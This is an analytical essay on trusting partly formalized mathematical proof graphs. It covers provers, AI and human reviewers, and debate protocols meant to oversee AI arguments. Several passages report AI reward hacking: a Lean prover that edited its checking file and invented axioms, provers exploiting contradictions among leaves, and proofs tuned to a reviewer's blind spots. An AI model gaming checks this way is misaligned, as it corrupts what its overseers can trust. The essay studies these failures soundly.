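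An automated prover can also test a formal leaf directly by trying to prove its negation, which is an exact statement too. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while solving competition problems in Lean. A language model drafts a blueprint of formal lemmas. A prover then works on all the lemmas in parallel, with access to the Lean compiler and a search tool for Mathlib. If it finds a counterexample to a lemma, it can submit a proof of the negation, and another step revises the blueprint.

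Chung and colleagues tested the system on PutnamBench, a set of 672 Lean statements based on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Over up to sixteen rounds of revision, the prover refuted proposed lemmas on 292 of the problems (43%), with between one and four refuted on each. The whole run cost only $294 in model fees.

One of the blueprint's false lemmas stated that if a function f from the natural numbers to the integers never decreases and satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n) for all m and n, then it is a power function, n ↦ nᵏ. The prover refuted this with the function that is zero everywhere, which is not a power function because every power function equals 1 at n = 1.

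These results are good evidence that automated provers can catch the kind of false lemma that language models produce by accident, but weaker evidence that they can catch an error that everyone has failed to find. The 292 problems are those on which the prover refuted something, and there is no matching count of the false lemmas it missed. Chung and colleagues write that the prover more commonly ran out of budget without proving or disproving a lemma. It then had to write a diagnosis, and one permitted diagnosis was that the lemma was false but the prover could not disprove it.

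Computing small cases has similar limits. It works well when a claim about all whole numbers fails early. But in every range that people have tabulated, the number of primes up to x is smaller than a standard estimate called the logarithmic integral, and Littlewood proved in 1914 that this inequality fails infinitely often. A leaf asserting the inequality for all x would be false but would pass every numerical test that anyone has run. A claim that some unspecified constant exists may be impossible to refute by any finite calculation. A prover cannot attack a prose-only leaf until someone has stated it formally.

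Failure to prove a leaf can help locate a false step. Suppose that T is false and a system keeps proving the leaves it can and splitting the ones it can't. At least one false leaf must remain open at every stage, because it has no valid proof. If the system is good at proving true leaves, eventually only a few leaves will remain open, including at least one false one. This reduction doesn't happen in the formal-logic construction, where the system can't prove the true leaves either unless someone can decide the added statements.

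In practice, a hard leaf and a false one may look much the same for a long time. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026), a paper on using computer systems to translate mathematics into a formal language, describes agents that reported progress by reducing a problem to one lemma after another while indefinitely putting off an essential part of the work. The number of green nodes can rise steadily meanwhile. Barnes and Christiano described a related problem for iterated amplification, a training method in which a model answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones. In that setting, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a division that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. They added that telling a bad division from a good one sometimes requires unpacking the entire tree.

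### The graph looks like an honest one

A graph's colours do not distinguish a false leaf from a true one, so readers would have to find a difference in the leaf's statement or its supporting prose.

Bad writing used to be a better sign of bad mathematics. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao says that people who were terrible at mathematics also wrote about it terribly and emphasized the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. In his experience, AI systems are better at sounding right than at being right, and their answers look convincing whether or not they are correct.

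Tao was speaking from experience, not measurement, about AI-generated proofs in general. His remark applies especially to partly formalized graphs, because the checked nodes don't depend on prose, while an informal leaf may have no other support. A fluent written proof of an unformalized lemma used to be some evidence that a competent person had thought it through. Fluency is much weaker evidence if a language model wrote the proof, so readers may lose a useful way to decide which of forty leaves to read first.

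Other warning signs remain. A lemma may be much stronger than specialists thought possible, or so close to the conclusion that it leaves almost nothing to prove. The dependencies may be odd, as when Tao saw that a proof did not use the lemmas around it. A specialist who notices one of these signs can refuse to accept the leaf until someone proves it. That puts the specialist in a better position than the experts in Barnes and Christiano's debates, who had to explain their suspicions to a judge who lacked their training.

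Honest graphs can have the same warning signs, though. New theorems often depend on a surprisingly strong lemma, and some leaves stay open only because they are hard. Barnes and Christiano also suggested that machine-learning models might use the strategy even though people are not naturally very good at it. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a large graph written by a capable model in an area that few people know, and much less plausible for a blueprint that specialists wrote and discussed lemma by lemma.

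### What machine-checked edges remove

The last premise is too strong. Where both the statements and the proof are formal, a kernel rules out claims that do not follow from the claims beneath them, which was one of the two ways the trees from the physics debates could fail. The construction with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 inferences where a reader might otherwise suspect an error. Once the kernel has accepted them, the reader has about half as many places to search.

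Formal definitions also stop a term from changing its meaning between steps. In Lean, the two meanings of "the iceberg" from the physics debates would be separate objects, and a theorem about one would not apply to the other without a proof connecting them. Such slips also occur in mathematics papers. The mathematician Andrew Granville told Live Science that some famous papers are wrong "because of little linguistic issues".

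Machine checking removes two other kinds of hidden error. The kernel rejects a proof that relies on the theorem it is supposed to prove, and every assumption in a checked proof is explicit, whereas readers of a prose proof have to find any unstated assumptions themselves.

All of this shortens the search for an error without making any leaf more likely to be true. If T is false and the edges are correct, at least one leaf must be false. Knowing this helps readers who can check the leaves well. It does not help them decide a leaf that is beyond their abilities, and it may make them overconfident if they count the green nodes as evidence for the open ones. Tao said that requiring AI systems to produce formally verified output would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but incorrect proofs. A graph with informal leaves gets that benefit only for its formal part.

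### How a false axiom can support everything

Entering a false leaf as an axiom creates a further problem. The Lean Language Reference gives an example of a false axiom that looks plausible. It comes from a result that the computer scientist Philip Wadler used in 1989, about functions that treat lists of every type in the same way. List reversal is one such function. Applying the same change to every element and then reversing the list gives the same output as reversing the list first. Wadler's result holds in programming languages that force functions to behave uniformly, but it is false in Lean.

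The axiom conflicts with Lean's classical logic, which permits a function that behaves differently for different types. In the example, the function returns an empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. If a list has one element that is not a number, replacing that element with 42 and then applying the function gives an empty list. Applying the function first leaves the list unchanged, and the replacement then gives a list containing 42. The axiom implies that these two results are equal, but they are not, so Lean can derive a contradiction and, from it, any statement.

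The same happens with any leaf that Lean's standard axioms can refute, even if nobody has found the refutation yet. A leaf that they can neither prove nor refute doesn't produce a contradiction by itself. Leaves that each look reasonable may also contradict one another, for instance if they come from papers with different conventions and weren't converted properly.

The false axiom affects only proofs that use it, directly or through other lemmas. If the author instead writes the leaf as an explicit hypothesis of T, no contradiction enters the library, but the theorem then applies only to a situation that cannot occur.

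A human author who derived a contradiction would probably stop and look for the mistake. Tao told Live Science that AI systems given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. An automated prover trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward when a checker accepts its proof. If it finds a contradiction among the leaves, it can use the same short argument to prove every open lemma that is allowed to depend on them, including the false ones. Training would then reward this shortcut just as it rewards a real proof, and the model may learn to prefer the shortcut because it is easier.

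Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, observed something close to this while training a Lean prover at the Chinese company Meituan. The share of accepted proofs rose suddenly around the 80th training step. They found that their checks confirmed that the code compiled and the target theorem was unchanged, but let the model alter the surrounding file. The tricks they set out to detect included axioms that the model had created itself. On 1,024 training problems, 97.6% of the proofs from the model that had learned to cheat passed the old checks, but only 27.9% passed a stricter one. After they corrected the reward and resumed training from the 80th step, 48.7% of the model's proofs passed the stricter check.

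That prover was exploiting weaknesses in its checker, and the results do not show how often it used an invented axiom. A false leaf in a blueprint would be easier to exploit in one respect, because the prover is allowed to use it. The system by Chung and colleagues limits the damage by showing the prover only the lemmas that the blueprint lists as dependencies of the one it is proving. It also automatically rejects any blueprint that declares an axiom. A false lemma can still support false nodes above it, but the prover cannot use it as a shortcut to every goal in the project.

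### Repairable lemmas and small graphs

Mathematicians often find that a lemma is wrong but the theorem is still true. Chung and colleagues describe two refuted lemmas in detail, and both had simple repairs. The false claim about power functions needed the extra condition f(1) = 1. In the other case, the blueprint stated that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its list of binary digits. Lean's library lists the digits in reverse order, so the zero belongs at the beginning, and the prover refuted the claim with n = 5. The system then corrected the lemma, made the same change in a lemma about multiplying by four, and dropped a chain of later nodes that depended on the wrong order.

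Formal edges help here because, after someone changes the statement of a lemma, Lean shows which dependent proofs no longer work. But these repairs succeeded because the theorem was true. If T is false, every repair that keeps a valid derivation of T must leave a false leaf somewhere, perhaps in a new lemma that nobody has examined. Repairing several lemmas is therefore no reason to trust T until someone proves the replacements as well.

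The size of real blueprints is a better reason to doubt that the whole problem carries over. The 53 graphs that Chen and colleagues collected have an average of about 20 informal nodes, some of which are not leaves. A team of specialists can read 20 lemmas, but it could not usefully read the millions of leaves in an argument that doubles in size at every level.

The comparison with actual debates is less reassuring. The trees that Barnes and Christiano drew had at most a few dozen nodes in the parts they expanded, yet the researchers could not easily find the flaws. Language models may also divide proofs much more finely than people do. Chung and colleagues instruct their model to make each lemma nearly trivial given the ones it depends on, and to use as many lemmas as the proof requires. This suits a system meant to prove every lemma, but if such a system stopped halfway through a large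 project, it could leave readers with many small claims that no specialist has considered.

### The version of the claim that survives

The strongest defensible claim is that a partly formalized graph can support a false theorem through a false leaf that nobody can feasibly locate, even if a kernel has accepted every inference above the leaves. The formal-logic construction establishes this, assuming there are enough statements that are undecidable in practice. Whether such statements can also look natural in a proof about, say, partial differential equations is an open question, and the case that ordinary blueprints usually contain them is weak.

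The risk is greatest when the leaves exist only in prose or make claims that small cases cannot test, provers fail on true leaves as well as false ones, and few people understand the subject well enough to suspect a false step. It is lowest for a short list of formal leaves about finite objects, where even a low-effort attempt to refute a false leaf has a good chance of success.

Nobody appears to have tested the claim directly. A direct test would use partly formalized graphs for false theorems, with flaws whose location even their makers did not know. It would compare how often specialists and provers found the flaws with how often they wrongly rejected graphs for true theorems. The nearest evidence is the record of refuted lemmas from Chung and colleagues. The errors in those lemmas were accidental, but all the leaves were formal, and the theorems were competition problems that a person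 can solve in an afternoon.

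## What checking only some of the nodes establishes

How much a reader can infer from the number of checked nodes in a partly formalized graph depends on where a false node would most likely be and how reliable the checks are. In an invented example, a theorem T rests on 200 nodes, none of them checked yet. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one node is false and a 50% chance that none is. "False" here means that the node's claim does not follow from the nodes beneath it or, if the node is a leaf, that the claim is untrue, so an error counts only once, where it enters the argument.

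If the reader checks ten nodes at random without making mistakes, the chance of finding an existing flaw is 10/200, or 5%. If all ten pass, the chance that the graph has a flaw falls only from 50% to 48.7%.

For the general formula, let p be the chance of a flaw before any checking, and let c be the share of that risk that lies in the nodes somebody then checks. All the checks can pass in two ways. Either there is a flaw among the unchecked nodes, which has probability p(1 − c), or there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flaw remains is

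p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

If 180 nodes chosen at random pass, c is 0.9 and the chance is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

In real projects, people and provers tend to finish the easy nodes first rather than choosing at random, and the easy nodes are usually the least likely to be false. Suppose the 180 finished nodes carried only 20% of the risk and the other 20 carried 80%. Then c is 0.2, and the chance that a flaw remains is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The graph is 90% green, just as it would be with random selection, but the reader has little more reason to believe T than at the start.

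The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance that there is a flaw divided by the chance that there isn't. If every checked node passes, the odds are multiplied by 1 − c. After 180 random nodes pass, a reader who began 50% sure of a flaw is at 9%, one who began at 90% is at 47%, and one who began at 10% is at about 1%. Someone who already knows that T is false, like the honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, stays at 100% however many nodes pass, and checking 180 nodes only narrows their search from 200 nodes to 20.

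The assumption of at most one flaw matters less than the starting odds. If each node instead had the same small, independent chance of being false, and the chance of at least one flaw were still 50%, checking 180 nodes would leave a 7% chance of a flaw rather than 9%.

### Reviewers who miss errors

A kernel without bugs never accepts an invalid proof, but people and language models reading prose sometimes do. Let s be the chance that a reviewer who examines the false node notices the error. A flaw escapes with probability 1 − sc, which replaces 1 − c in the formula. If a reviewer with s = 80% reads all 200 nodes and passes them, there is still a 17% chance of a flaw. That chance is higher than after a kernel check of 180 random nodes, but much lower than after a kernel check of the 180 easiest.

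A second reviewer with the same skill helps a great deal if the two make unrelated mistakes. Both then miss a flaw only 4% of the time, and the remaining chance of a flaw falls to about 4%. Reviewers who share blind spots help less. Suppose a fraction b of flaws is invisible to every reviewer of a certain kind, and each reviewer catches any other flaw with probability t. Then n reviewers all miss a flaw with probability

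b + (1 − b)(1 − t)ⁿ.

If b is 10% and t is 8/9, a single reviewer still catches 80% of flaws. But two reviewers leave a 10% chance that the graph has a flaw, and adding more reviewers can't bring that chance below 9%.

| What somebody checked, with every node passing | Chance that the check misses a flaw | Chance that a flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random nodes, by kernel | 95% | 49% |
| 180 random nodes, by kernel | 10% | 9% |
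| The 180 easiest nodes (20% of the risk), by kernel | 80% | 44% |
| The 20 most doubtful nodes (80% of the risk), by kernel | 20% | 17% |
| All 200, by one reviewer with s = 80% | 20% | 17% |
| All 200, by two such reviewers with unrelated mistakes | 4% | 4% |
| All 200, by two such reviewers with the same 10% blind spot | 11% | 10% |

Reviewers also reject true claims, which limits how many checks are useful. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions a language model's argument one detail at a time and accepts the conclusion only after enough checks pass. The paper proves a limit on how often the person accepts a false conclusion, whatever strategy the model uses. The limit requires known bounds on how often each check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If a claim has J requirements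 and the person picks one at random to check, the check exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/J.

Checking a few nodes is unlikely to find a single flaw in a graph of 200. To keep the chance of missing it to 5%, a reviewer would have to check 190 different nodes chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra check is also another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. A reviewer who wrongly rejects only 1% of true nodes would pass all 190 nodes of a correct graph about 15% of the time. In practice, a rejected node would get a second look, which takes more time but rejects fewer correct theorems.

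Some claims allow much better random checks. A test of whether a matrix C is the product of A and B can multiply both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones and compare the results. If C is wrong anywhere, the results differ at least half the time, so five independent tests miss an error at most once in 32 tries. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a few small checks of this kind meet their error targets, while one direct calculation by a person using the same effort would not. The test works because each comparison combines every entry of the matrix. Reading one lemma of a proof graph usually gives no such information about the other 199.

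### Nodes that resist formalization

So far the reader has chosen which nodes to check. When an automated prover tries every node in the graph instead, its failures are also evidence. The prover can never prove a false node, so failing to prove a node is some evidence that the node is false, although the prover may also fail on true nodes.

Suppose the prover can prove 90% of true nodes, with its failures spread at random among them. It proves 180 of the 200 nodes and gets stuck on 20. A correct graph would also leave it stuck on about 20, so the reader should still put the chance of a flaw at 50%. In general, if the prover proves a true node with probability r and leaves m of N nodes unproved, the odds of a flaw change by a factor of

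(m/N) / (1 − r).

Here that is 0.1/0.1, or 1. The chance of a flaw would fall to 20% if the prover got stuck on only five nodes, and rise to 67% if it got stuck on 40.

The total risk is the same, but all of it now lies in the 20 unproved nodes. Each has a 2.5% chance of being the false one, up from 0.25% before the prover started. If a reader had instead checked 180 random nodes and found no errors, each of the remaining 20 would have a chance of only about 0.45%. Both methods leave fewer nodes to search, but a node is more suspect if a serious attempt to prove it has failed than if nobody has tried.

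A failed attempt to prove a node makes the node more suspect, and how much more depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed if the node was true. A failed attempt to prove a short inequality should worry a reader more than a failed attempt to prove a theorem whose basic definitions are missing from Mathlib. Projects that record both nodes only as "unproved" lose this distinction.

A project can also begin with the doubtful nodes. In the example, checking the 20 nodes that carry 80% of the risk leaves a 17% chance of a flaw, compared with 44% after checking the other 180. The Liquid Tensor Experiment followed this order. In December 2020, Peter Scholze publicly asked users of proof assistants to formalize a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid" real vector spaces. He thought it might be his most important theorem. But the proof was so intricate that he still had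 small doubts about it, and he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details.

A team led by Johan Commelin began with the technical result at the centre of the proof and formalized it in Lean in about six months. They found only small imprecisions, and Scholze said that the formalized result covered the part he had been unsure about. The rest took until July 2022, largely because the team had to build standard algebra that Mathlib lacked. By mid-2021 less than half of the work was done, but most of the doubt was gone. The team could start with the doubtful part because Scholze knew which part it was. In an obfuscated argument, or a long graph drafted by a language model, there may be nobody who knows which steps to doubt.

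### When an automated prover gets stuck

In Goedel-Architect, the blueprint-based system by Chung and colleagues, the prover writes a diagnosis when it runs out of budget, and this guides the revision of the blueprint. If the prover judges a lemma true but too hard, it also proposes smaller lemmas that would imply the original. The next version of the blueprint keeps the lemmas that already have proofs, although a change further down can reopen some of them. The system doesn't count a problem as solved until it has proved every lemma.

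One stuck lemma stated that a polynomial of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five different integer roots must have more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover used up its budget on low-level algebra, but its diagnosis contained the right argument. If only the leading coefficient is nonzero, the polynomial is x⁵, whose only root is 0. If one other coefficient is nonzero, the polynomial has the form x⁵ + axᵏ. For k of 2 or more, 0 is a repeated root. For k = 0 there is at most one integer root, and for k = 1 there are at most three. The system made each case a lemma, and the prover proved all of them in the next round, so the original lemma was true and had only been too large for the prover.

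The results on PutnamBench give a rough idea of how often true theorems look stuck. The system solved 200 of the 672 problems with its first blueprint and 508 after sixteen rounds of revision, which left 164 with at least one unproved lemma. Chung and colleagues then made further attempts on the unsolved problems, starting from proofs in ordinary language, and solved another 89. So more than half of the theorems that had looked stuck were provable. (Individual lemmas in the abandoned blueprints may still have been false.)

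Chung and colleagues report no rate of false lemmas. Their counts per problem imply between 292 and 1,168 refuted lemmas in total, but calculating a rate would also require the number of lemmas the system proposed.

### How often reviewers find errors in prose proofs

Readers have to check the informal nodes that no prover can. Recent studies have measured how well language models do this, mostly on complete solutions to competition problems. These results are only a rough guide to s for a single node, because a reviewer of a whole proof has more steps to check but also sees more context.

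Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had models judge 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had already labelled the proofs correct or incorrect. With a general prompt, a majority vote of five judgments by the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, 58% of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

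Training on human-graded proofs also made the model stricter. With a third prompt, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. Mahdavi and colleagues then tested the trained model on solutions to problems with numerical answers, which a program can check. The share rose only from 60% to 63% on these, which was within the noise. They suspect that training mostly taught the model to detect stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, and did little to improve its mathematical reasoning.

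They also report that the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus, a large set of graded proofs, are an estimated 90.4% accurate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the labels on 87.7% of the test proofs, so agreement with the labels can no longer distinguish a strong model from the human graders. Superficial cues also improve scores on this set. A rule that marked a proof incorrect if the problem contained the word "triangle", and otherwise correct if the proof contained a row of three hyphens, was right 65% of the time and beat GPT-4.1. These cues help because language models often get geometry wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which produced more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens.

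A single accuracy figure does not give s, because it mixes missed errors with false alarms. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by capping the share of valid proofs that a reviewer may wrongly reject, then measuring the share of invalid proofs the reviewer rejects. This suits research, where valid proofs of hard problems are rare and discarding one is a serious loss.

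Their system, OSVerify, first looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter. A second stage examines each alleged error separately, judging sixteen times whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the solution if enough of the sixteen judgments find any one error fatal. For comparison, a voting method asks the same model sixteen times whether the whole solution is correct. The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate a reviewer facing problems beyond their own ability, and gave them no reference solutions or proof assistant.

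With gpt-oss-120b and a 5% limit on false rejections, the shares of invalid proofs rejected were:

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On the research problems, which are the closest to a blueprint's informal leaves, the untrained system still passed 42% of invalid proofs. A reader who thought such a proof had a 50% chance of being invalid should still put the chance at about 31% after it passes. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the valid proofs in the test sets. Even so, the system would save experts time. If one candidate proof in ten is valid, experts would read about five passed proofs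 for every valid one they find, compared with about seven under voting.

Asking the same model more often did not make up for its weaknesses. Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes from 1 to 64, and most of the curves flattened within the first few dozen. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, since repetition removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. Mahdavi and colleagues combined different judges on the related task of picking the best of several proofs, and generally did no better than with the best single judge. Both results suggest that a long list of AI approvals deserves less confidence than one would calculate by treating the reviewers as independent.

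Nie and colleagues also tried their method on research papers, using stronger commercial models. A draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question that had been open for more than 50 years, contained a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. If the rounds were independent and each had even a 30% chance of catching the mistake, all twelve would miss it only about 1% of the time. This case shows that strong models can miss the same error in many reviews, though not how common such errors are.

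The system also found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it was given, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. In proof-graph terms, these arguments had false nodes under true theorems. The result does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the system missed.

Comparable measurements of human referees are scarce. The 90.4% estimate concerns competition problems, which have known answers and solutions that usually run to a page or two. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others that resembles node-by-node review, in that each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

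### Proofs written to mislead

The wrong proofs in these benchmarks appear to be ordinary failed attempts. Mahdavi and colleagues used solutions that models had written while trying to solve the problems, and Nie and colleagues describe theirs similarly. The Manin mistake was also an accident. None of these results measures how well a reviewer would catch an error that an author wanted to hide.

That difference could be large. A reviewer with s = 80% against accidental errors may have a blind spot covering 10% of them. If an author can find that blind spot and put every error there, s falls to zero and the reviewer's approval is no evidence that the proof is correct. This can happen without the author intending it, because training a model to write proofs that a particular reviewer accepts will, over many attempts, reward whatever errors that reviewer misses.

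Zhang and colleagues tested a deliberately deceptive prover, but on questions with short answers instead of proofs. In their simulations, one language model, the prover, defended an answer and another challenged it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields. In two stress tests, they told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. In the main simulations, answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

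This is mildly encouraging evidence about crude deception. But no people took part, and a model that must defend an assigned wrong answer on the spot has much less freedom than one that can design a 200-node argument in advance. Proofs with deliberately hidden flaws would be a better test, especially if some reviewers worked alone and others had an opponent to debate.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

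The largest recent collection of AI-written mathematics mixes formal and informal proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in a public repository, arranged in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI warned that the level of verification varied and that proofs that had not been formally checked might contain errors.

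Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a figure from the repository that about 42% of the main results had Lean formalizations. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may count different things, but by either one, OpenAI released at least about as many unverified results as verified ones.

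Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it also revised fourteen others. The error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the revisions as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and a fix to an outdated citation. The later Infobae article cites *The Conversation* for the claim that some of the corrected papers had errors that invalidated their conclusions, though other changes, such as a clearer hypothesis, may be minor.

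The accounts disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, both drawing on Retraction Watch, credit OpenAI, and Fakti.bg specifies an internal audit. The later Infobae article, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. If the audit found it, OpenAI's own checks caught a serious error, though only after publication; if outsiders did, they missed an error that other readers noticed within a day.

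It is unclear from the news coverage whether any of the seventeen manuscripts had a Lean proof, which would be the most useful fact for judging partial formalization. The kernel would have rejected a formal proof that contained the sign error, so the three withdrawn manuscripts probably had no complete formalization of the affected argument. But a Lean proof might have proved the theorem by a different argument, as happened with the polynomial example by Bastounis and colleagues, or proved a slightly different statement.

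The withdrawals do show one error spreading along the edges of a graph. Two manuscripts failed because they relied on a construction in a third, and readers could have checked everything else in those two without finding a problem. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that an error spread among several manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

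The seventeen manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but they reflect only the problems that people found and acted on within about a day, so 2.4% is not an error rate. If that first round of checking caught half of the manuscripts that needed changes, another seventeen would remain, and if it caught a tenth, about 150 would remain. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification.

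The formalized results may also be unevenly spread across the subject. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field, number theory. According to Infobae, he told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal verification. Both one in thirty and one in seven are far below the 42% for the whole collection. The sample is small and was picked by one specialist, but it is a reason not to treat the overall figure as the chance that a given result in number theory has a machine-checked proof.

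## Debate protocols for errors that nobody can locate

The mathematicians who read OpenAI's unformalized manuscripts do so without an opponent assigned to expose errors. Debate would supply one, but the original rules require the opponent to point to a false claim, which nobody can do in an obfuscated argument. Researchers have since designed two protocols for this problem. In doubly-efficient debate, one side writes out its argument in enough detail that the other can check every step. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one.

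### Writing out the whole argument

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the rules of doubly-efficient debate. The first debater writes a transcript of every step behind its answer and predicts what a human would say wherever a step calls for human judgement. The second debater points to one step it claims is wrong. The judge reads only that step, consults a human at most once, and decides the whole debate on that basis.

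A flaw cannot stay hidden under these rules, because every step is simple enough for a debater to check. An honest opponent can read the transcript and stop at the first false step. This takes only slightly more computation than working out the answer honestly, even if the dishonest debater has far more computing power, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the transcript is. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater could no longer just claim that a range of numbers contains no prime factor. He would have to write out a division for every candidate, which would take more than 10³⁰⁰ lines, and any shorter transcript would contain a step that the opponent could show to be false.

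In a proof graph, every informal leaf would need a written proof with steps small enough for a mathematician to judge one at a time. A cited leaf would need the proof from the cited paper and the proofs of whatever that paper relies on. An AI opponent would read all of it, and a mathematician would rule on a single step. This would save a great deal of human time, and it would work in subjects whose basic definitions Mathlib lacks. But a proof that detailed is already partway to a Lean proof, which a kernel can check without an opponent.

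Under the rules, debaters also can no longer skip most of the argument, which was the main attraction of debate. Suppose a proof has 1,000 lemmas and each takes 1,000 steps to prove, for a million steps in total. A debater who could list the lemmas and then prove only the one the opponent disputed would write 2,000 steps. But the opponent has to choose a lemma before seeing its proof. If neither side knows which lemma is false, the opponent may have to work through all 1,000, which would eliminate the saving. Li and colleagues consider writing the full transcript infeasible in most cases.

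*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also proposes a way to keep the shortcut. The opponent would challenge the first debater to solve a related problem in which the opponent has secretly planted the answer. In the factoring case, an honest opponent could multiply two large primes of her own and ask which range contains the smaller one. If the dishonest first debater can't answer, the judge has a reason to distrust his claims about the factors of RSA-2048. According to the post, the idea works in some cases and fails in others. Multiplying two primes is easy, but there is no obvious way to plant a false lemma that resembles a suspicious leaf about partial differential equations.

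### Giving probabilities to subclaims

In the prover-estimator debate designed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one model, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, gives probabilities. The estimator begins by giving a probability for the prover's answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
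2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. It can therefore say that exactly one of them is false without saying which.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for scoring, and so whether the current claim would hold. If the new probabilities disagree with the earlier one in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains on average and the estimator loses the same amount. If they disagree in the other direction, the prover pays.
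5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round tests the estimator's probability for it.

The debate ends with a human judging a claim small enough to check, and the prover gains or loses the difference between the verdict and the estimator's probability. The prover can also earn a small opening reward, and its chance of doing so rises with how much the estimator's first estimate favours its answer.

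Suppose the prover uses the RSA-2048 argument and claims that the number has no prime factor up to its square root. The estimator runs a primality test and gives this claim a probability of 0%. The prover then splits the range into two parts that are equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that neither does. The estimator assigns a 50% chance to only the first claim being false and a 50% chance to only the second being false. This leaves no chance that both claims are true, which agrees with the original 0%, so the prover gains nothing from the split.

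The prover then splits the lower part, which the estimator gave a 50% chance of being factor-free. The estimator gives each new piece a 25% chance of containing the factor, which leaves a 50% chance that neither does. These estimates are again consistent with the earlier one, and the average gain is zero whichever direction the prover names.

The result of the debate depends on the truth only through the judge's final check. Suppose this check comes after ten cuts, when the estimator gives the chosen piece a probability of 1,023/1,024 of being factor-free. If the prover says this estimate is too low, it will nearly always be right and gain 1/1,024. But about once in 1,024 debates, the piece will contain the factor and the prover will lose 1,023/1,024. Its average gain is therefore exactly zero. Under the older rules, the same prover would have won nearly every debate.

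An honest prover does better against a dishonest estimator. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, the prover can follow the subclaim whose probability is furthest from the truth. The estimator can then keep lying until the judge exposes it, or start telling the truth in some round, where its new probabilities will clash with its old ones. The stakes grow each round, so the prover's gain at that point outweighs all its earlier losses.

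### The guarantees and their assumptions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result for each side. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover can win if it can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up and its way of splitting the claim is stable. Stable means roughly that small errors about subclaims can't have a large effect on the main claim. If ρ measures how much such errors can grow in one split, and the debate has d levels, the honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. If each assumption holds for 99% of questions, the guarantee covers at least 98% of them.

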